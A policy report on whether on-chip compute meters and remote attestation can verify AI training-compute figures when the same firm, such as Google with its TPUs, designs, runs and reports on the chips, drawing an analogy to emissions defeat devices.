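# Self-attestation by AI chip operators and the emissions defeat-device precedent

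## Who designs, runs and measures AI chips

Self-attestation by AI chip operators is a proposed arrangement in which a regulator would learn from a company's own chips how much computation the company had used to train its AI models. The company would design the chips, run them in its own data centres and hold the keys that sign their readings. The emissions precedent comes from vehicle makers, most famously Volkswagen, whose vehicles controlled pollution well in the official test and much worse on the road. In both cases, an authority depends on equipment whose behaviour the manufacturer controls. The link is only an analogy for now, because regulators do not yet use on-chip meters and there is no known case of a chip operator falsifying one.

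An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia sells accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

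A rough figure for a training run follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, would need about 39 days to perform 10^25 operations, a threshold in European law, if they achieved 30 per cent of that peak. *TPUv7*, an industry analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), gives 30 per cent as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia hardware. An outsider can estimate the number of chips fairly well from purchases and power supply, but the share of peak speed and the running time are recorded in the operator's logs. Both greatly affect the estimate of total operations. At 60 per cent of peak, the same chips would finish the same work in 19 days.

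A usage meter is circuitry or firmware (low-level software stored in the device) on an accelerator that records how much computation the chip has done, so that an outside party could receive a measurement instead of relying on a guess. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty hardware mechanisms that regulators might use and lists on-chip metering among those that look technically plausible but still lack a working prototype.

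A defeat device is a design that makes emission controls work less well on the road than in the official test. Laws differ on the exact definition, and much litigation has depended on the differences.

### Four roles

Between a chip and a figure on a regulator's desk there are four jobs, and different companies can do them.

The chip designer decides what circuits and firmware the chip contains, and therefore whether it has a meter and what the meter counts. A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan makes the silicon, and a firm such as Broadcom often helps turn a customer's design into a product. The data-centre operator installs the chips, powers them, updates their firmware and keeps records of which jobs ran where. The model developer decides what to train and knows which of those jobs belonged to the same model. Under the rules now in force, the developer is normally also the one who sends the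 figure to the regulator and answers for it.

| Role | A developer rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company | Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Google |
| Data-centre operator | The cloud company | Google |
| Model developer | The developer | Google |
| Party that reports to the regulator | The developer | Google |

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company counts chip-hours for billing, so a developer that under-reported a training run would have an invoice that contradicted its report. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using such records for regulation, with cloud companies acting as intermediaries that keep records of large customers and verify what those customers declare. They judged that billing information and basic technical data would probably be enough to work out how much compute a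 job had used. Ansari agrees that the records already exist (chip-hours, types of accelerator, power draw, network traffic) and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. However, a provider's records do not cover chips on a developer's own premises, and nobody adds up the records across providers.

Nvidia is also an outsider in this arrangement. It may well prefer lenient rules, since they would help it sell chips, but it has little reason to want a meter that reads low for one particular customer.

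When Google trains Gemini, none of these outsiders is involved. Google may charge one department for using another's machines, but both departments belong to Google. Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover this case, so that an AI company could not escape the rules by classing its usage as internal. That would close a legal gap, but there would still be no outside company with its own records of the usage. The following sections use "self-operated fleet" to mean accelerators designed by the firm that also runs them and trains its own models on them.

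### Which companies design their own chips

Google is the clearest example of a company that operates its own AI chips. It put TPUs into production in 2016, and Patel and colleagues report that it trained Gemini 3, like every earlier Gemini, entirely on them. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, published in November 2026, Google's chief technologist, Vahdat (2026), still listed training and serving Gemini first among the uses of TPUs.

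Amazon designs accelerators called Trainium and runs them in its own data centres, but the most prominent models on those chips belong to Anthropic. According to Patel and colleagues, most of the training and inference infrastructure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Amazon designed and operated the Trainium chips, while Anthropic developed the model.

Microsoft and OpenAI entered chip design with chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Microsoft already uses its Maia 200 to run its Copilot assistant. In October 2026 it announced a successor, the Maia 300. It may deploy more than a million of them in 2027 for its internal AI services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026)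 reported that Microsoft wants the Maia family to become its main system for running models.

OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI did the core design itself with help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By August it expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place within the year and was well into work on a second generation. The first generation is not meant for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic was looking into a chip of its own.

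Meta has invested in custom AI chips, according to *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom* (Mitchell, 2026), which does not say how far that work has progressed. By October 2026, Meta was also serving AI in production on its rival Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

Chips other than Google's also matter for training compute. Reinforcement learning, a standard later stage of training, has a model produce many attempts at a task and then adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, so a developer could run that part of its training on chips that nobody sold or described as training chips.

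Google has also rented its TPUs to cloud customers since 2018. In July 2026 its executives described the beginnings of a commercial hardware business, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). By November, Vahdat counted nearly 100 customers, including frontier AI laboratories, and said that customers could now put TPUs in their own data centres. Oracle plans to offer TPUs through its cloud in 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026).

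The largest deal that Patel and colleagues describe covers a million TPUs for Anthropic. Anthropic was to buy 400,000 of them outright, for about $10 billion, to be installed in facilities outside Google's control. It would rent the other 600,000 through Google's cloud, at an estimated $42 billion. Google designs all the chips but operates only the rented ones. OpenAI may end up with a different split. It has been in talks to put some 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre leased from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*. Such a landlord would not see what the chips compute, though it might well know how much electricity they draw.

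An outside customer that buys TPUs could compare a future meter's readings with its own logs, which would probably reveal a crude fault or bias in the meter's design. The customer would learn nothing directly about the firmware on the chips that Google keeps.

### The rules that depend on training compute

Legislators have used training compute as a quantitative proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

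California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26.

The US federal government also had a threshold from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. The order required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and colleagues were particularly interested in another part of the order, which was meant to have cloud companies report when foreign customers trained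 highly capable models, so that the government would have a source other than the developer.

A compute threshold gives a developer more reason to care about its own total when that total is close to the threshold. Undercounting a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by a tenth takes the model out of the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 FLOP. The same undercount makes no legal difference for a run at five times the threshold.

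Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that companies report about themselves. None had an independent technical check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. Nor could any of them detect a developer that stayed under a threshold by splitting its training across reporting boundaries. The comparison is a little uneven, because the US order had been out of force for over a year when Ansari wrote, and the UK has no threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. But the finding holds for the EU, where the threshold has legal force today, and the two state laws also leave the counting to the developer.

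Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that self-reporting might not be reliable, because companies had growing incentives to obscure the results. They also noted that governments had no robust system of random inspections. Their argument is about motive and does not show that any developer has filed a false figure. A large company also has reasons not to file one, the first being that some of its employees would know.

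An on-chip meter could help a regulator check a developer's declaration when another company designed the chip. If a developer rents Nvidia chips, for example, the regulator could compare the declaration with a reading from Nvidia's device. But Google designs its own TPUs and trains Gemini on them, so with the same kind of meter in a TPU, both numbers would come from Google. A cryptographic signature would show which key had signed the reading, but Google would hold that key. The recurring problem in the rest of this report is how much a reading is worth when the firm being measured built the meter.

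## What an on-chip usage meter would count

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed three main designs for a usage meter. One reuses counters that accelerators already contain, a second scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and a third puts a separate processor between the chip and everything outside it. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it fully. Deploying it widely enough would take another four years, so a programme that began now would give a regulator good coverage some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

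The designs differ in what they measure and in who can alter the measurement once the chip is running.

### Counters that chips already contain

Nvidia's H100 has performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. The counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic between chips. A counter goes up by one each time a particular event happens in the circuits. Software reads it before and after a job and subtracts to get the total for that job.

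A meter could count instructions and convert them to arithmetic operations. Accelerators have instructions that multiply two small tables of numbers in one go. Multiplying one 16-by-16 table by another takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the meter could record that instruction as about 8,000 operations. The conversion factor would sit in software or firmware. If the factor for one common instruction were 10% too low, the meter would undercount every job that used that instruction.

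Firmware would also have to keep the running total. If a 64-bit counter went up by one for each operation, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second would fill it in under 13 hours. A training run lasts for months, so the firmware would have to save the count regularly and add up the saved counts.

Such a meter takes in electrical events on one chip and outputs a number for that chip over some period. The chip's designer, such as Nvidia for an H100 or Google for a TPU, writes the firmware that turns those events into the number. Ansari also reports that RAND, an American research institute, suggested adding logic that would hold the counters to a maximum set by a licence.

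Using the counters already on the chip is the cheapest option. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a dishonest party, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use them in the near term, for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. When a company operates its own fleet, assuming that it cooperates means assuming much of what the regulator wants to find out.

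### Thousands of small security blocks

James Petrie, a researcher who has worked on several of these designs, proposed something closer to a prepaid electricity meter. Many small blocks on the chip each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block holds a usage allowance and subtracts from it with each authorised computation. When the allowance runs out, the block shuts off its circuitry.

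To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licence issuer sends back a signed licence that matches it. The block checks the signature against a key in the chip's permanent memory and then adds the new allowance. The random number keeps an operator from using one licence twice.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari estimates that the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area.

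This design lets a chip keep computing as long as it receives licences. A regulator would learn about usage indirectly, from the licences. If the blocks work, an operator cannot have used more than the total allowance it received, but it may have used much less, because a careful operator would keep some in reserve. Fixed circuitry performs most of the functions, so there is little firmware to write or for an operator to change later. If the regulator issued the licences, it would have its own record of the total allowance, even for Google's TPUs.

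But Google would still design the blocks. Having 10,000 copies makes it hard to tamper with a finished chip, because disabling one block leaves the rest working. It doesn't protect against a mistake or a deliberate weakness in the design, which would be in every copy. Ansari also objects that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

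*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to or from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, block or encrypt them. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret information on both chips and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

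The guarantee processor could count operations from the program, without relying on the accelerator's own counters. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n operations on any chip. An accelerator inside the enclosure could not easily do useful work uncounted, since its instructions and results would have to pass through the guarantee processor.

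The meter could output a total, or a signed statement that a training run stayed below a limit, without details of the model. Petrie and colleagues wanted information to leave the device only if the owner had allowed it and could review it. They also wanted the processor to be able to enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a run above a certain size.

FlexHEG differs most from the other designs in its firmware, which would be open source so that outsiders could audit it and the chip's owner could compile it from the published code. An update would take effect only if a quorum (a minimum number of parties from a fixed group) had signed it. If the group included a regulator and the quorum were set suitably, Google could not by itself change the meter on its TPUs. The processor could also stop the accelerator if the owner did not install updates about every three months.

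That arrangement moves some of the trust to whoever makes and seals the enclosures. Petrie and colleagues wrote that all the parties would need to be satisfied with how that supply chain is monitored, perhaps through random inspections.

In August 2024, FlexHEG's designers were working on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of which was the price of the AI chip. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but expected the research to take several years and did not know whether a secure version would make the whole package too slow or expensive. Twenty months later, Ansari still listed as an open question how much sending all traffic through one processor would reduce performance, and noted that the processor is a single point of failure.

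Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would matter a lot for a company like Google, whose older TPUs would otherwise have no meters until it replaced them. The estimate counts from when somebody starts the work. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of research first.

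### Two ways to estimate a training run

Without meters, developers estimate their training compute. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes two common methods and lets providers choose either.

The hardware-based method, shown earlier, multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved (which the guidelines call "utilisation") and the running time. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer's public description of a model lists 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50 per cent is an assumption, and at 30 per cent the same chip-hours would give about 4 × 10^23. A working meter would count operations directly, so the calculation would no longer depend on assumed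 utilisation.

The architecture-based method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The guidelines also give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

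The formula is an approximation for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For those, the calculation requires the number of active parameters, which developers often keep secret.

The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other. Chip-hours come from the data centre, and parameters and tokens come from the research team. A disagreement between the results does not by itself prove misreporting, because one common cause is innocent.

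### One training run, three totals

Suppose that a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and they run for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The hardware-based method gives:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture-based method gives only 1.6 × 10^25 because it leaves out recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a quarter of the chips' work was recomputation.

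The utilisation figure also depends on whether recomputation is counted. These chips ran at 40 per cent of peak with recomputation included and 30 per cent without it, so an engineer who reports 30 per cent is not necessarily describing a slower run than one who reports 40.

A company could also lower the total through its choice of number format. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, or in 8 bits with less precision, and many do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. The company might argue that an 8-bit operation is half as much work and should count as half. If the whole run used 8-bit arithmetic, and the chip's peak speed in that format were 10^15 operations per second, counting each operation as half would reduce the total from 1.6 × 10^25 to 0.8 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

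| What the company counts | Total, in FLOP | Position relative to the EU threshold | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Acceptable |
| Everything except recomputation | 1.6 × 10^25 | Above | Acceptable |
| Everything except recomputation, with 8-bit operations at half weight | 0.8 × 10^25 | Below | Not acceptable |

Under the guidelines, a provider may leave out the recomputation of activations but must count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The example run is above the threshold with or without recomputation.

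A provider's estimate is also allowed to be off by up to 30 per cent of the figure it reports, so a report of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a true total as high as 1.3 × 10^25. An error of the full 30 per cent would still leave the example at 1.2 × 10^25, so the margin alone could not take it below the threshold. A provider cannot simply deduct the margin, because the reported figure must be accurate within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement. The provider must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission allowed the margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished.

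### What a correct count leaves out

A perfect meter on every chip in the example would count 2.1 × 10^25 operations. To reduce that total to the permitted figure of 1.6 × 10^25, someone has to report how much of the work was recomputation. Performance counters would not help much, because a repeated multiplication uses the same circuits as the original. The company's engineers know the amount from their training code.

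Other parts of the guidelines depend even more on what a computation was for. Providers must, as a general rule, count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the work for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. But it may leave out:

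- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something, and failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers.

These distinctions can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 6.7 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of the same size takes another 4 × 10^24. If that text is private training material, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. If the company kept a tenth of the text and counted only the compute used to generate that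 tenth, it would get a total of 8.4 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

Generating text for training looks very similar on the chip to answering customers, so a chip-level count would include both. The operator would have to separate them, because work done only to answer customers does not belong in the training total, and a fleet that serves a popular chatbot does an enormous amount of it every day.

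The thresholds also apply to models, while a meter of this kind counts the operations of a single chip. In the 60-day example, each of the 10,000 meters would record about 2.1 × 10^21 operations. To calculate a model's total, a regulator would need to know which chips worked on it and when, and that information is in the operator's scheduling records. An operator that assigned a fifth of the model's chip-hours to "exploratory research" in those records would lower the total by a fifth without tampering with any meter.

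FlexHEG could narrow this gap. According to Ansari, its guarantee processors could track operations without counting the same work twice. Scher and Thiergart describe how a processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the workload the operator declared. That would make it harder to pass off training as something else. Deciding whether an experiment contributed to a model's capabilities or only to what the staff knew would still require human judgment or an agreed rule.

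The meter would also need to count the types of operation included in each law's threshold. California's includes integer operations, which a meter limited to floating-point arithmetic would miss.

### What outsiders can check today

The public has little to compare with a developer's own figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and in many cases considerably fewer. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that relayed a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic.

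In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who regularly estimates the size of AI models, revised an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov had guessed that each model in the series had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP under the formula. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter as much. Nesov also assumed 16-bit instead of 8-bit training and lowered the assumed utilisation from 60 or 70 per cent to perhaps 40, partly to keep the estimate consistent with what Anthropic probably earns from running the models.

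Both versions were reasonable readings of the public evidence. Nesov changed the estimate because Anthropic had published a number, which outsiders cannot check either. Similarly, in March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a correction from a writer after Anthropic told the writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculative estimate of around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of compute. Such an estimate depends heavily on how much of that supply went to one training run rather than to research, customers and other models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how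 they allocate their compute and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. Such figures would improve outside estimates, but they too would come from the companies.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. If that is right, a regulator would learn less about risk each year from even an exact meter. The meter would still show whether a model had crossed a legal threshold. Kaplan's figure shows this only in part, because a model below 10^26 operations is under the Californian and New York thresholds but could be at nine times the European one.

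A regulator that can demand records could do better than Nesov by comparing Anthropic's total with Google's and Amazon's chip-hour records. It would have no such outside records for Gemini.

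## What a chip's signature proves when its maker also runs it

A usage meter would send its readings to a regulator who may never see the chip. The usual way to make such a message believable is remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement about its identity and software for another computer to check. Companies already use it for other purposes. For example, a bank's server might reject a machine that cannot show it is in a known good state.

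If the device is one of Google's TPUs, the regulator needs to know what the signature covers and who supplied the information used to check it.

### From a factory key to a signed report

The chip receives or generates a private key and a public key in the factory. It signs messages with the private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot produce new ones. The manufacturer records the public key, or issues a certificate for it, so that others can recognise the chip later.

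Each time the device starts, a small program in its permanent memory measures the next program before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every bit of the program. With the common SHA-256 method it is 256 bits long, and the smallest change to the program gives a completely different hash. The next program then measures the one after it, and so on. The device adds each result to a running record:

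new record = hash of (old record + hash of the next program)

Hash functions are designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash. A program that loads later therefore cannot rewrite the record to hide what loaded before it.

To get a report, the distant party sends the device a random number. The device signs that number together with the record and, if it is a meter, the operation count. The random number shows that the signature is new, but the count may have been stored for weeks before the device signed it.

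The distant party then checks the signature against the public key and compares the record with reference values, the results that approved software should produce.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not a formal standard. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. An endorser vouches for the device and its key, and a reference value provider lists the acceptable measurements. The manufacturer is typically both. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

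For a usage meter, the roles might fall like this:

| Role | Nvidia chips that a developer rents | Google's TPUs training Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | A chip in the cloud company's data centre | A chip in Google's data centre |
| Endorser | Nvidia | Google |
| Reference value provider | Nvidia | Google |
| Verifier | The regulator, or a firm it chooses | The regulator, or a firm it chooses |
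| Relying party | The regulator | The regulator |

The regulator could run the verifier itself in both cases. With TPUs, however, it would be checking a report from Google's chip against Google's lists of keys and approved firmware.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract or change its keys, since the owner could then forge evidence. Their examples include mobile phones, whose owners did not make them. They also describe companies that vouch for their own equipment. This is sensible when a company wants to keep tampered machines off its own network, because it would deceive only itself by vouching for a bad one. A company reporting to a regulator has no such built-in reason to be strict.

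### Three claims behind one reading

Suppose a TPU reports 2.1 × 10^21 operations, the per-chip figure from the earlier 60-day example. To rely on that figure, the regulator has to believe that the report came from that chip, that the chip was running the approved meter firmware, and that the firmware counted correctly.

A valid signature is good evidence that the report came from the chip if nobody else could have signed it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports without having the chip. Google could do this without breaking into a TPU. It could create a new pair of keys on an ordinary server, add the public key to its list of genuine chips, and sign any count it liked. A regulator that copied the list when the chips left the factory would notice later additions but miss an entry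 that was false from the start.

The measurement is evidence of which firmware the chip was running, provided that it covers everything that affects the count. Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits, a security company that audited WhatsApp's private AI service, heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Settings such as feature flags can change what a program does while its hash stays the same. If a meter kept its conversion factors in a settings file that the start-up process did not measure, an operator could lower the count without changing the hash. The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. An attacker who later took control of the operating system might alter the software in memory.

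Neither the signature nor the measurement is evidence that the firmware counts correctly. If every conversion factor in the approved firmware were 10 per cent too low, the chip would report 1.9 × 10^21 operations. The signature would still be valid and the hash would still match, because the reference value is the hash of the faulty firmware. To find the error, someone would have to read the code or test the meter on a job of known size.

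A person who reads the code must also know that the chip has the same code on it. The best way to establish this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets an identical file, and so an identical hash. According to Gloria Z, full reproducibility is not yet normal practice. A common substitute is a build service that both sides trust to identify which source produced which file.

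A true report can also mislead by covering only part of what the hardware is doing. Cloud servers often run several virtual machines, which are separate software computers on the same hardware. One of them could send an accurate report about itself while the operator trained a model in another. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, hiding 1 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 chips in this way, at 10^15 operations per second each, would yield 10^24 operations in about 100 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take more than three years. A meter in the chip's circuits, below all the virtual machines, would count the hidden work too.

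### How Google attests its own TPUs

Google already uses attestation on TPUs, but to protect privacy, not to meter training compute. In November 2025 it launched Private AI Compute, which lets phones send personal data to Gemini models in its data centres. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised that no one but the user, not even Google, could access the data. The service is relevant here because Google operates the fleet it runs on and asks outsiders to rely on the attestation result.

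The hardware root of trust is Titan, a small security chip that Google first designed in 2014 and now installs on its servers and other equipment. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes how each chip gets its identity. A machine tests and sets up the chips in a locked room at a contractor's factory, with cameras in all four corners and nobody inside. Each chip generates its own secret with a hardware random number generator and burns it into fuses. A second Titan chip, called a Scribe, collects the new chip's public key without learning the secret and signs a record of the key, which goes into a registry at Google.

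When a server starts, Titan holds the main processor in reset while it checks its own firmware and then the processor's. Google signs both. The signing key for Titan's firmware is in an offline device, and several people must cooperate to use it.

These precautions would greatly hinder a thief or a dishonest employee. They constrain Google much less, because it runs the registry and controls the signing keys.

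A phone's request then passes through a chain of checks, which *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes in detail. The phone encrypts the request with a public key that comes with its software. Keystore, a Google service, holds the private key and will use it only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. Servers further along the chain, including those with the TPUs, also use Borg Prime tokens to authenticate to each other.

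Borg Prime is therefore the verifier, and it compares the reports with reference values that Google keeps internally. The phone is a relying party that never receives the evidence. It can confirm only that the server it connects to has access to the right key.

The servers that receive and forward requests use processors from AMD rather than Google. These processors encrypt their memory and isolate the work from the rest of the machine. The TPUs, which run the model, depend on Google's own security platform.

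Google also publishes hashes of the service's server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any requests. The company therefore cannot later pass off a cleaned-up version to an auditor as the original. But a hash does not show what a program does, and an outsider without the file can check only the hash.

### What NCC Group examined

Google hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to review the system. Ten consultants worked remotely for a total of 100 person-days and did the technical reviews between April and September 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, 64 on a closer look at selected parts and 15 on the public report.

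The consultants considered the TPU platform only in the architecture review, which covered the whole design. Their more detailed review covered the software for encrypted connections, the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved programs, crash reports and the rules for outgoing data. The AMD platform and the phone apps were out of scope. The most detailed work therefore did not cover the chips that run the model, where a usage meter would be.

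Anderson and colleagues list eleven findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. The consultants also record where they had to rely on Google. They had no permission to look at crash data directly, so Google's staff crashed three programs on purpose while they watched on a shared screen. According to Google's documents, only those three programs handled raw user data, but the consultants had no feasible way to confirm this. They also could not tell whether the log covered every settings package that might affect security. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to recognise a genuine signing key, so a file signed with an attacker's key could have passed.

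At the time, only Google and auditors it gave internal access to could check whether anyone had compromised the system's components. Google said it was still developing the procedure.

The reviewers concluded that users would be well protected from malicious insiders, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They wrote that Google could have Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered server that sent a second copy of the data elsewhere. They did not attribute this to carelessness, because whoever designs and builds a chip can add a hidden channel to it. The known ways around that, such as computing on encrypted data or splitting the work among independent companies, are far too slow. Researchers can use them for simple tasks like generating a signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

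Protection from insiders matters a lot to someone with private messages on a phone, because a snooping administrator is probably a bigger danger than Google's management deciding to read them. A regulator would mainly worry about management deciding to underreport compute, and a meter with the same protections as Private AI Compute would offer little direct defence against that.

A signature from a chip whose maker also runs it would offer some assurance in Google's case, because Google runs Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware under separate procedures that are meant to stop any one person from subverting them. If a meter had similar controls, an executive would need help from several people to falsify its readings, and each of them would know. A false count is also easier to detect than a data leak, because it can be checked against physical evidence such as electricity use.

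### What Google has opened since

In November 2025, Google said future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. It also promised more audits, better access to code and binaries, and rewards for finding vulnerabilities in the service. There is no clear evidence that it has delivered any of this, although it may have done so without much publicity.

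The service has changed since NCC Group reviewed it. The system NCC Group reviewed kept user data only in working memory, for as short a time as possible, and never wrote it to disk. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a layer of persistent memory for such data. A meter's firmware would also change over the years, so a review of one version would provide little evidence about the next.

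Google has been more open about a system it hosts for Apple. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, June 2026) reports that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that manages the servers, so that outsiders could inspect it. The system uses Nvidia's GPUs as accelerators, not Google's own chips, but it does show that Google can open this layer of its cloud when an important customer asks.

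### Apple's published software

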